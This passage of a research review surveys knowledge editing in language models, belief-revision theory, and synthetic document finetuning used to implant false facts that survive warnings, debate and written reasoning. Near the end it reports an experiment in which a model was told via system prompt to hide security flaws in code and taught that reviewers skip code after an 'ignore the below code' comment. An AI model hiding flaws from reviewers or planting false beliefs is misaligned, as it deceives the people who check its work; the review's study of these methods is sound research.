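### When the model writes out its reasoning

Written reasoning should get around the layer problem. Once a model has written "The prime minister is Rishi Sunak", his name is part of the text, and the model only has to recall who his wife is. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, written steps raised ROME's multi-hop score from 7.4% to 19.9% and MEMIT's from 7.0% to 11.8%, while the unedited model's score hardly changed. The gain is consistent with the layer-order explanation, but both scores stayed well below the 33% to 36% expected from the model's recall of the individual facts.

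Some newer models reason at length before they answer, and this written reasoning can undo an edit altogether. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3-32B with several methods and tested it with and without written reasoning. They removed MQuAKE questions that the unedited model could not answer from its original knowledge. This control is stricter than Zhong and colleagues', but an edited chain may still require a fact the model knows less well, such as the name of Sunak's wife instead of Johnson's.

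| Method | Direct question, immediate answer | Direct question, written reasoning | Multi-hop question, immediate answer | Multi-hop question, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 93.2% | 28.9% | 12.8% | 11.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Finetuning on direct questions | 100.0% | 99.3% | 23.7% | 27.1% |

AlphaEdit's edits succeeded on 97.6% of direct questions when the model answered immediately, but on only 35.5% when it reasoned first. This drop occurred even though nobody had contradicted the model or mentioned the old fact. The finetuned model kept the new facts while reasoning, but it still failed most of the multi-hop questions.

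Gao and colleagues created a second test set, FictBio, to check whether the model drops these facts because they are absurd. Its changes are realistic, with invented people taking over posts such as government offices and company leadership. Written reasoning still reduced AlphaEdit's success on direct questions from 96.5% to 17.5%, so absurdity cannot be the whole explanation.

Ren and colleagues found a similar problem in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller reasoning model. In the cases they examined, the edited model could produce the correct next token but then returned to the outdated fact as it reasoned. In the running example, it might begin with "Rishi" and end by discussing Johnson's marriage. Some of the reasoning contained plausible but invented explanations, and some ignored the original question. After single edits with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 43.0% of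 direct questions but answered 8.9% of the portability questions correctly. With ROME, the figures were 36.0% and 18.0%. A general loss of reasoning ability is unlikely to explain AlphaEdit's result, because the model's accuracy on mathematics problems stayed close to its original level even after 100 edits.

### Reasoning that rejects the edit

Models that reason about pictures sometimes reject an edit openly. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model receives a photograph of the Central Library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, and an edit that identifies the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit appears to work almost perfectly under teacher forcing, but when the model writes freely, it recognises the library and rejects the edit.

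To detect such cases, the researchers counted an edit as a "grounded success" only if the answer was correct and the written reasoning based it on the new fact. They tested edits supplied in the prompt, using a new photograph of the same subject. Vision-R1, which reasons in writing, had a success rate of 57.2% when the photograph was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it contradicted the edit. LLaVA-1.5, which does not write out its reasoning, had rates of 99.7% and 92.3%.

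Some of these rejections are sensible. A person who was told that a well-known building in Mexico City was an Oxford college would also trust the photograph over the claim. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model believes an implanted fact when nothing in its input contradicts it. After finetuning, none of Vision-R1's answers were in its usual reasoning format, so some of the failures after edits that changed the weights may reflect damage to the model.

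### Training a model to use the new fact

Gao and colleagues argue that editing methods fail because they teach a fact as an isolated statement, which a model can memorise without connecting it to anything. Their own method trains the model on questions that depend on the new fact:

1. A language model writes a short background story that explains the change and connects it to older facts.
2. The model that is to learn the fact suggests related things it already knows and writes questions that combine them with the new fact. After a change of chief executive at McDonald's, for instance, one question asks for the slogan of the company led by the new person.
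3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
4. A second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

If c is the story, q a question and r a response, the training adjusts the student's weights θ′ to minimise

D_KL(p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q)),

which measures how far the student's probabilities for each response differ from the teacher's. The student can reduce this difference only by answering as if it had read the story.

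When answering immediately, the student got 89.0% of the MQuAKE questions right, compared with 17.6% for AlphaEdit. A student trained the same way on direct questions got 36.0%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from practice in using the fact. The test included questions with unfamiliar wording, but some training questions may have covered the same consequences. If the student had already practised naming the new prime minister's wife, a correct answer would not show that it could work out other consequences on its own.

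The student's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when it reasoned in writing. One of its implanted facts was that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj. The student recalled this, labeled it "fictional" in its reasoning, and reverted to its earlier knowledge. The doubt was reasonable, since Thaw, an American millionaire, died in 1947, years before Bhardwaj, an Indian film director, was born. When the researchers also trained the student on the teacher's written reasoning, its accuracy with written reasoning rose to 83.0%.

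The realistic changes in FictBio did not require this extra training. A student trained only on final answers got 93.8% of the multi-hop questions right when it answered immediately and 94.4% when it wrote out its reasoning first. On questions that required two or three new facts, written reasoning raised its score from 71.9% to 99.0%. So a model can learn a new fact and still use it when reasoning, at least when the fact fits what it already knows.

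### Supplying the fact when it is needed

Retrieval avoids much of this training by finding the new fact and placing it in the prompt. In Ren and colleagues' tests with their reasoning model, a simple retrieval system called SCR also did better than weight edits, scoring 85.0% on direct questions and 41.9% on portability. The portability score is a useful standard for judging weight edits, because the model failed more than half of these questions even with a system to supply the new fact.

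A supplied fact can also disrupt the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared the steps that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took before and after edits to 300 MQuAKE chains. The steps should stay the same, since a question about the prime minister's wife requires the same two lookups whoever holds the office. None of the methods they compared, including three that left the weights unchanged, scored above 0.65 on a scale where 1 means identical steps. In some cases, the model began to resolve the conflict between the new fact and its own knowledge instead of continuing with the question.

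Their solution, DecKER, separates planning from facts. The model first writes a plan with blanks, such as "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is [1]. The spouse of [1] is [2]." A retrieval system then looks for an edit that applies to each blank, and the model fills in the remaining blanks from memory. DecKER correctly answered up to 59.0% of questions about MQuAKE's invented edits, compared with 7.0% for AlphaEdit. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a planner to split the question into simpler ones, then answers them using a graph of the facts that the edit affects.

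Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, trained models to reason from whatever fact the retrieval system supplies. They used worked examples, then reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format. With retrieval alone, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 55.1% of CounterFact prompts, and the training raised this to 93.6%. On their measure of multi-hop inference in MQuAKE, they report 92.0% for their method and 73.6% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's score is about ten times what Wang and colleagues found, so scores from different studies of MQuAKE are not comparable. Fu and colleagues also used 2,000 MQuAKE items in training, which may have helped their method.

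### Following a fact without believing it

A person can suppose that Sunak is prime minister and name the prime minister's wife without believing that he holds the office. A correct multi-hop answer based on a supplied fact is therefore weak evidence of belief. With DecKER, the model doesn't even have to suppose this, because the retrieval system fills in Sunak's name and the model only has to supply his wife's name.

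The training behind *CRANE* directly rewards this compliance. When a picture contradicts the edit, the model earns full reward for using a word such as "however" and referring to the new fact in its reasoning. After this training, it used the edited fact as an intermediate step in 96.9% of multi-hop questions with contradictory pictures, but answered only 40.8% of them correctly. The model had learned to put a supplied fact ahead of what it saw, which it could do without believing the fact. The gap between the two percentages is another reason not to count every wrong multi-hop answer as a failure to use the edit.

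A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is using a fact without believing it. When Gao and colleagues gave the teacher model new facts as isolated statements instead of stories, its reasoning sometimes included remarks such as "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge, I have to go with it." Student models trained on such reasoning learned to treat the new fact as a temporary assumption for answering particular questions. So moving a fact from the prompt into the weights does not by itself make the model believe it, because training can also teach the model to treat the fact as an assumption.

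## An edited model compared with an ideal Bayesian reasoner

Multi-hop questions test only consequences that are certain, but much of what people conclude from a new fact is only probable. Someone who thought an acquaintance had studied architecture, then learns that he studied law, should be less sure that he works as an architect, though he still might. To score a model's answers about probable consequences, researchers need to know how much each probability should change.

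In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues looked for a standard for judging edits in the philosophy of belief revision, which studies how a rational person should fit new information into existing beliefs. They concluded that for many edits nobody can say what the right result would be. They then built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right result, and compared an edited model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

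### Making room for a new belief

The leading logical theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats belief as all or nothing. A person's beliefs form a set of sentences, K, which also contains everything that follows logically from them. Nobody works out all the consequences of their beliefs, so K is best understood as what the person is committed to believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the usual definition of revising K by a new sentence p:

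K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The first step, K ÷ ¬p, removes "not p" and enough other beliefs that "not p" no longer follows from the rest. The second step adds p and whatever then follows.

For the Rome edit, suppose K contains "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Nothing in Paris is in Rome". Together these imply that the tower is not in Rome, which contradicts the edit, so the reasoner must give up at least one of them. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the less "entrenched" belief, meaning the one less useful for explanation and reasoning. The general statement about the two cities is more useful than the location of one building, so under his proposal the reasoner gives up "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

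AGM sets six basic conditions for a revision. One, Success, requires the new set to contain p, and efficacy measures something similar. Another requires the new set to be consistent whenever p is, which an edited model violates if it places the tower in both cities. A third requires logically equivalent sentences to lead to the same revision, and ROME doesn't meet it because it writes a statement and its reversed form separately.

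These conditions often leave a choice about what to give up. In *The Web of Belief* (1978), the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian illustrate this with a murder case with three suspects. A hotel register places Abbott in another city, and Babbitt's brother-in-law vouches for Babbitt. Cabot has only his own word that he was at a ski meet. An investigator therefore believes that Abbott and Babbitt are innocent and that one of the three is guilty. Then television footage shows Cabot at the ski meet.

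The investigator's beliefs are now inconsistent. One solution is to suspect Babbitt, which also means no longer trusting the brother-in-law. Another is to look for a fourth person who stood to gain from the murder. Quine and Ullian recommend suspending judgment between the two until there is more evidence. Learning that Cabot is innocent does not settle which old belief was wrong, because that depends on the evidence for each.

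### Revising degrees of belief

Bayesian theories replace all-or-nothing beliefs with credences, or degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core rules. Credences must obey the laws of probability, and new evidence must change them by conditionalization, which means setting the credence of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplying the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

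A well-known argument for the first rule uses bets. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so buying both for $105 guarantees a $5 loss.

Even a short edit can lack a clear result, because under conditionalization the right answer can depend on credences so small that nobody would normally think to measure them. One of Hase and colleagues' examples is the news, from a reliable source, that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 98% that Obama is American and Trudeau Canadian, 1% that both are American, 0.5% that both are Canadian, and 0.5% that both are from some third country. The news rules out the first possibility, and multiplying the others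 by 50 gives 50%, 25% and 25%. If the person had started with 0.5% for both being American and 1% for both being Canadian, the most probable answer would now be that both are Canadian.

Bayesians disagree about whether these starting credences, known as priors, must be more than coherent. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent priors, while objective Bayesians also require them to be free of bias. If the subjective Bayesians are right, two believers could draw different conclusions from the same edit and both be rational.

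### When an edit has no single right result

Priors can matter even when they seem to have little to do with the new fact. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "Everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of this evidence depends on how many objects are still unobserved. If every raven seen so far was black and the apple was the last unobserved object in the world, it would prove that all ravens are black, but if countless objects were still unobserved, it would be almost no evidence.

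An edited model's surprising answer might therefore come from a faulty revision or from an unusual background belief. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers.

Edits that deny a familiar fact have a similar problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, several alternatives would be plausible, with little reason to prefer any of them. The philosopher David Lewis suggested judging such cases by the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

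The consequences are even harder to work out when the edited statement supports many others. If the moon were made of cheese, the history of the solar system would have to be different, and the history of space exploration might be too. NASA might have brought back cheese from the Apollo missions and told the public it was rock. Researchers may want to try such edits because they are a hard test of an editing method, but their correct results are also the least clear.

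Quine's image of a web helps to explain this, with observations at the edge and logic and mathematics near the centre. In *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, Carlson (2015) argues that a belief is central when other beliefs depend on it, so that giving it up removes the reasons for holding them. Reluctance to abandon a belief isn't enough to make it central, because people are also reluctant to abandon their observations, which are at the edge. Beliefs about what the moon is made of are less central than logic, but far more depends on them than on beliefs about where the prime minister lives.

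Edits also usually lack a source. Quine and Ullian point out that people trust a respected encyclopedia more than a television commercial, and this affects how they respond to a new claim. "The Space Needle is in London" might be a reliable report, a joke or the start of a novel, and each calls for a different response. AGM's Success condition requires a believer to accept the new sentence whatever its source, which is why it is the most controversial of the six conditions. Hase and colleagues want researchers to be able to write any belief into a model, but they also want models to resist false claims from untrustworthy users. Anyone designing a test has to specify which of these two abilities it measures.

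Even with a clear edit, the correct probabilities may be hard to find. If biologists discover a new species and a model learns that it is a vertebrate, experts could reasonably disagree about how likely the model should think it is that the species is venomous. If half of them said 10% and half said 90%, the average of 50% would match none of their views. Some test items are also too vague to score. For example, one test set labels as false the claim that Los Angeles is known for its food.

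A reasoner shouldn't spend unlimited effort tracing every consequence of a new belief. People who observe one confusing thing normally think about it for a while and then move on. An AI system would face a similar trade-off between tracing consequences and completing its tasks, but editing studies rarely compare methods using equal amounts of compute.

### Whether a few training steps can revise a belief

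Hase and colleagues also question whether editing uses any ability to revise beliefs. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text. Chat models then usually undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a fixed set of human ratings to adjust them towards highly rated answers. Neither stage requires a model to absorb a new fact and adjust its other beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few training steps on "Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*" to make it do so.

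However, Hase and colleagues cite work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models sometimes learned more during finetuning from the kinds of text that had proved useful for predicting later data. This resembles giving more weight to a reliable source, so models may have some ability to do this, which editing methods could use.

It is also unclear how to edit a credence. A model could express 80% confidence by giving "*Cowboy Carter*" a probability of 80%, or by writing "*Cowboy Carter*, I am 80% sure of it" with a probability of 100%. Raising the title's probability to 95% might leave the stated confidence unchanged. If an edit made the model certain to write the full sentence, the title would become certain too, and the model would look overconfident to anyone who read only the token probabilities. RLHF encourages models to express doubt in words, or not at all, so it may change whether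 token probabilities or stated confidence better reflect a model's credence.

A companion paper, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, proposes a definition based on token probabilities. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, a(p), and all those that disagree, d(p). The model's credence is then

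cr(p) = a(p) / (a(p) + d(p)).

If a model has a 60% chance of agreeing with a claim, a 20% chance of disagreeing and a 20% chance of avoiding the question, its credence is the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of agreeing or disagreeing, or 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This definition leaves out remarks such as "I am quite sure", so that researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its credence. It offers a useful check on edits, because an edit can make a model write a new answer without making it say "yes" when asked whether that answer is true. The definition would not work for a model that lies, and it doesn't settle which form of expression an edit should change.

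### An artificial world with known probabilities

To avoid many of these problems, Hase and colleagues built a world in which they set the relevant dependencies themselves. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, covering about 47,000 subjects and ten relations, and paired the relations so that one in each pair affected the other. For example, where a person was educated affected their probable occupation, and where they were born affected their citizenship.

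The training corpus had ten sentences for each fact, written in a simple artificial language, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". At least six of the ten gave the main answer, and the others could give different answers. The corpus also included statements labeled true or false, some of which contained "and", "or" or "not". It totaled 204 million tokens. A transformer with 83 million parameters, trained from scratch on about five passes through the corpus, learned more than 90% of the facts.

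The ideal reasoner was a statistical model fitted to the same corpus. It counts each sentence as one observation and starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer. As a made-up example, suppose there are only two possible schools, and eight sentences say that Green attended a school of architecture while two say he attended a law school. Adding the imaginary observations gives probabilities of 9/12 = 0.75 for architecture and 3/12 = 0.25 for law.

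Next, the reasoner looks at the occupations of everyone who attended each school. Suppose the counts, again with one imaginary observation added for each occupation, give these probabilities:

| School | Architect | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 18/20 = 0.9 | 2/20 = 0.1 |
| Law | 2/10 = 0.2 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

Before the edit, the probability that Green is an architect is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725.

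The edit states that he attended the law school. Instead of treating this as certain, the researchers counted it as just enough new observations to give the edited statement a probability of at least 0.95. In this example that takes 168 observations, since (3 + 168) / (12 + 168) = 0.95. The probability that Green is an architect falls to

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235,

and the probability that he is a lawyer rises from 0.275 to 0.765. An ideal reasoner would now name a different occupation, without being certain of it.

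### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small addition to the weights. They restricted the addition to rank one, as in ROME, and trained it for 40 steps to produce the new answer. They generated 5,000 test cases, and about half of the edits only repeated the main answer already in the corpus.

The table shows how often the model's answer matched the one the ideal reasoner considered most probable. The last two columns cover only edits that should have changed the answer about the dependent fact, such as the person's occupation.

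| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Dependent answer should change: before | Dependent answer should change: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation, another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Dependent relation, another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

The model learned every edit, with almost no effect on other subjects. But when an edit should have changed a dependent answer, the model gave the right one only 1% of the time. A model that kept all its old answers would have scored close to zero, because the correct answers had changed, so the low score doesn't mean that the edits damaged the model's memory. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The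 model gave the new place of education but did not infer the new occupation.

The model's probabilities showed the same pattern. For these edits, their average difference from the ideal reasoner's fell from 0.20 to 0.04 on the edited fact but rose from 0.34 to 0.59 on the dependent one.

The researchers also checked whether the model's own probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, its probability of completing a sentence with a given answer should equal its probability of calling the completed sentence true. Each score below is the average difference, across all edits, between two quantities that should be equal, so 0 would be perfect.

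| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an answer and calling it true should be equally probable | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| "A and B" should fit the probabilities of A and B | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "A or B" should fit the probabilities of A and B | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The edits made only the first score clearly worse. They raised the probability of the new answer without a matching rise in the probability of calling it true, and the model didn't accept the statement that Coates had studied at the new place. Edits that corrected facts the model had failed to learn fixed the answer every time, but they also raised the average difference from 0.33 to 0.54.

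The other three scores compare only the model's probabilities of calling sentences true. If the edits barely changed those probabilities, the scores would stay the same, so stable scores do not show that the model revised its beliefs coherently.

### How much the comparison shows

The model was incoherent before anyone edited it, so most of its logical failures are weak evidence about the effects of editing. It had memorised many sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", apparently without learning what those words mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. But AlphaEdit's edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also mostly failed on two-hop questions, which test consequences that are certain, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

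The experiment also tested only one editing method, which trained the model on a single prompt. The result therefore doesn't show how the model would respond to methods that train it on many documents or on questions about a fact's consequences.

The model may also never have learned that education affects occupation. It could have answered questions about Green's occupation correctly before the edit by memorising the sentences about him. Researchers could test this by training the model on a new person's place of education but not their occupation, then asking for the occupation. If the model did no better than chance, its failure after the edits would reflect the lack of a general belief about education and occupation as much as a failure to revise its beliefs.

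The ideal reasoner also gives no special weight to the corpus's statements about Green's own occupation. Once it knows his school, it relies on the combined record of everyone who went there. This is correct in the artificial world, where a person's school determines the probability of each occupation. In ordinary life, someone who had read several times that Green was an architect would probably still think so after learning that he had studied law. The 1% score is strong evidence that the edits did not spread to dependent facts, but weaker evidence that a sensible reader of the same corpus would have changed those answers.

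The companion paper, by Hofweber and colleagues, raises a more basic objection. They argue that beliefs aim at truth, whereas a model that has only been pretrained aims to predict its training text, which may contradict itself. Requiring such a model to be coherent would conflict with that aim. They think the requirement can apply to models trained further to be truthful or trained on text selected for its truth. Hase and colleagues' model had neither kind of training, and they deliberately put conflicting sentences in its corpus. By this argument, the model's incoherence was not irrational, although the experiment still measures how far the model was from an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

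### How models update on evidence in the prompt

Later studies of Bayesian updating mostly give a model evidence in its prompt instead of editing its weights. They help show whether language models have an ability to revise beliefs that goes unused when their weights are edited.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested pretrained-only models from five families. It used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between the changes in a model's credences and the changes that Bayes' theorem predicts. Larger and more capable models were more consistent with the theorem, so findings from a model with 83 million parameters may not apply to them. But the correlation depends only on the direction and relative size of the changes, so a model that always changed its credences by half the correct amount could still get a perfect score.

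*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extended the measure to models' stated and internal beliefs in multi-step interactions. It found that models could update in a roughly Bayesian way, but did so less well as the interactions went on.

Another approach is to calculate what a model should conclude from its own estimates. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% probability and estimates that a piece of evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. After seeing the evidence, it should give the claim a 75% probability. *BASIL* (2025) makes this type of comparison, using "beliefs" to mean only the probabilities that a model gives when asked. Hase and colleagues' test was more demanding because it compared the model with an outside standard. A model can pass a self-consistency test even if its starting estimates are unreasonable.

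Such tests can also be too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models' final credences came close to those calculated from their own estimates. But in one of its experiments, more than 95% of each model's answers treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Under Bayes' theorem, any nonzero starting credence in the other hypothesis then becomes complete certainty, so this experiment barely tests how well the models weigh uncertain evidence.

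A harder test is whether a model reaches the same conclusion when the same evidence comes in a different order, as Bayes' theorem requires. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) asked models to decide whether to convict a defendant. The models came close to Bayesian updating by default, but became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Such differences persisted even when the prompt told the models to update as a Bayesian would.

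*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) is more negative, concluding that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. It also finds that current models could already make complex updates with suitable tools. Together, these studies suggest that many models can partly weigh evidence they read. Training a model to give one new answer doesn't necessarily use that ability, which could help explain why the same model often infers more from a fact in its prompt than from one in its weights.

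Editing can also damage this ability. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examined how models choose between a retrieved document and their stored knowledge, using unedited facts. After 1,000 edits, one model scored the same as the unedited model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But its selective-prediction error, which reflects how poorly a model judges when to rely on an answer, was about twenty times as high as after random weight changes of a comparable size.

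## Implanting false facts with thousands of synthetic documents

Many language models can weigh evidence they read, but training a model on one new answer seems to make little use of this ability. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) gives the model much more to learn from, and it has produced the best evidence so far that an edit can change what a model believes. Researchers have used it to implant false facts, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

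### Writing the documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the procedure that later studies build on:

1. The researchers start from a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true. In the cake example, bakers in this world also use frozen butter.
2. They reduce the description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and then thinks of specific documents of each type.
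4. The language model writes several documents for each idea.
5. It then criticises and rewrites each document, removing placeholders such as "[Name here]" and anything that contradicts the described world.
6. The researchers finetune the target model on the finished documents, so that it learns to predict their text as it did in pretraining.

The description of the world can settle questions that a one-sentence edit leaves open, so that the documents agree with each other. For example, if gravity followed a different law, the description can specify whether the length of Earth's year would change. This agreement matters to how well the implanting works. Wang and colleagues at first found that the rewriting step greatly strengthened the implanted beliefs, but then discovered that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the description, so some drafts contradicted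 it. Once they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly.

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each fact, or 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate. They added 40,000 pages of ordinary web text and put a short marker at the start of every synthetic document. Without these precautions, a model taught a false story about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. The marker helps because the model learns to write about the drug when the marker is present, and ordinary conversations don't contain it.

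### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Grade | What it conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Nothing in the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
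| Before the training data ends | Reports of a particular event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic knowledge of the world | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

In the earlier study, Wang and colleagues classed the cake instructions as egregious, along with the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographic location.

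Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the description into a separate edit, such as changing 350 to 450 in a sentence about the best temperature for cakes.

The probability the model assigned to a false fact before training was a good predictor of whether SDF would succeed. It accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests.

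### Using the fact without a reminder

Someone who believed in the new cake temperature would apply it without being told to. The researchers therefore gave the models tasks for which the fact mattered but which did not mention it:

- Practical tasks included writing the code for a smart oven or building a web page with a baking recipe.
- Causal questions asked about a direct consequence, such as safety rules about temperature in commercial bakeries.
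- Fermi estimates asked for rough calculations built on several assumptions. One asked for bakeries' equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last, which in turn depends on how hot they run.

Another language model judged whether each answer better fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. SDF models usually answered in line with the implanted fact, though less reliably when it was egregiously false. The implanted facts sometimes affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model taught the false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. All the documents were in English, but the models gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

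AlphaEdit did poorly on all three types of task. But prompting did about as well as SDF, so these tests can't distinguish a model that believes a fact from one that is only acting as if it were true.

SDF models may also score well partly because they bring up the implanted subject too readily. Even with the web text and the marker, they mentioned it somewhat more often than the original model did. One of the 24 facts was an invented discovery that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes in finance and psychology, the SDF model described the discovery at length and arrived at $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the discovery but estimated $23 million, about the same as the AlphaEdit model, which did not mention it. The SDF model evidently connected the discovery with demand for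 the programmes, but it also repeated several details from its training documents, so it is hard to tell how much of the answer was inference.

A related study, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, trained models on politically liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting shifts in opinion were weaker on questions further from the training topics, but still affected the models' behaviour on a separate test of gender bias.

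### Holding on to the fact under pressure

SDF and prompting gave different results in the next tests. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that supported the implanted fact, and had another language model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

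In one example, the implanted fact was that in August 2022 Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when in reality they rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both gave the true result, but the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. More generally, prompted models often gave up the false fact when challenged, while SDF models usually kept it unless it was egregious. In the debates, SDF models often tried to convince their opponent, citing details from the world described in their training documents.

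None of the ways the researchers tried to make a model think longer consistently weakened its implanted facts. They used SDF to implant six facts in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing, and encouraged it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. It reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. In one transcript, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with the same model, written reasoning undid most of AlphaEdit's edits, though the facts and questions were different.

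Still, a belief that survives a long chain of reasoning is less impressive if the reasoning never seriously tests it. The model changed sides partway through in at most 10% of its answers, in either direction. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they firmly believe, though future models might learn to.

The model did often give up the implanted fact under one kind of pressure, when the researchers made it appear that the model had run a web search and found a detailed account of the true facts. They then ran the reverse test on the unedited model, giving it search results that supported the false fact. For most types of fact, the unedited model gave up the true fact about as readily as the SDF model had given up the false one. The SDF model's reversal is therefore weak evidence that it did not believe the implanted fact. Earlier studies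 of conversations with edited models mostly lacked this comparison.

A model could also keep up a false claim by pretending to believe it. To check for this, the researchers compared SDF models with an unedited model instructed to pretend the fact was true. They put both in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The SDF models kept the false fact, while the pretending model was much more likely to drop it, at least for subtle facts and for events before its training data ended. If the SDF models had only been pretending, their training to avoid harm should have given them a reason to drop it too.

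### The inverse-cube law

Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter, but under the implanted inverse-cube law, it would cut the force to an eighth. The model taught this false law used it to solve physics problems, yet correctly identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law. Wang and colleagues had found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which applied the false law in a problem but rejected it when it could compare descriptions of both laws.

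This looks more like fragmented belief than like the inserted sentence in Dennett's story. Tom could do nothing with his sentence about a brother, whereas the model could calculate with the new law and draw conclusions about other planets. But if a person used a formula in their homework and called it false whenever someone asked, we would say they were following instructions or had not thought about it. Nobody had told the model to use the formula. It seems to have learned the new law well enough to rely on it when it wasn't asked whether the law was true, without losing its knowledge of the real one.

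A model may even act on an implanted claim that it would reject if asked. Wang and colleagues used SDF to teach a model that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then gave it a system prompt with instructions to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes added these comments, which would make the flaws easy to find. Yet when it could compare the claim with the truth, it almost always recognised the claim as false. Putting the claim in the system prompt also led the model to use the comments, so this experiment did not need SDF.

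*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post that repeats some of these experiments, concludes that language models lack crisp beliefs and have "more of a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies". The gravity model fits this description well, but the Kansas model fits it less well because its answers agreed across most of the tests.

### What probes can and cannot detect

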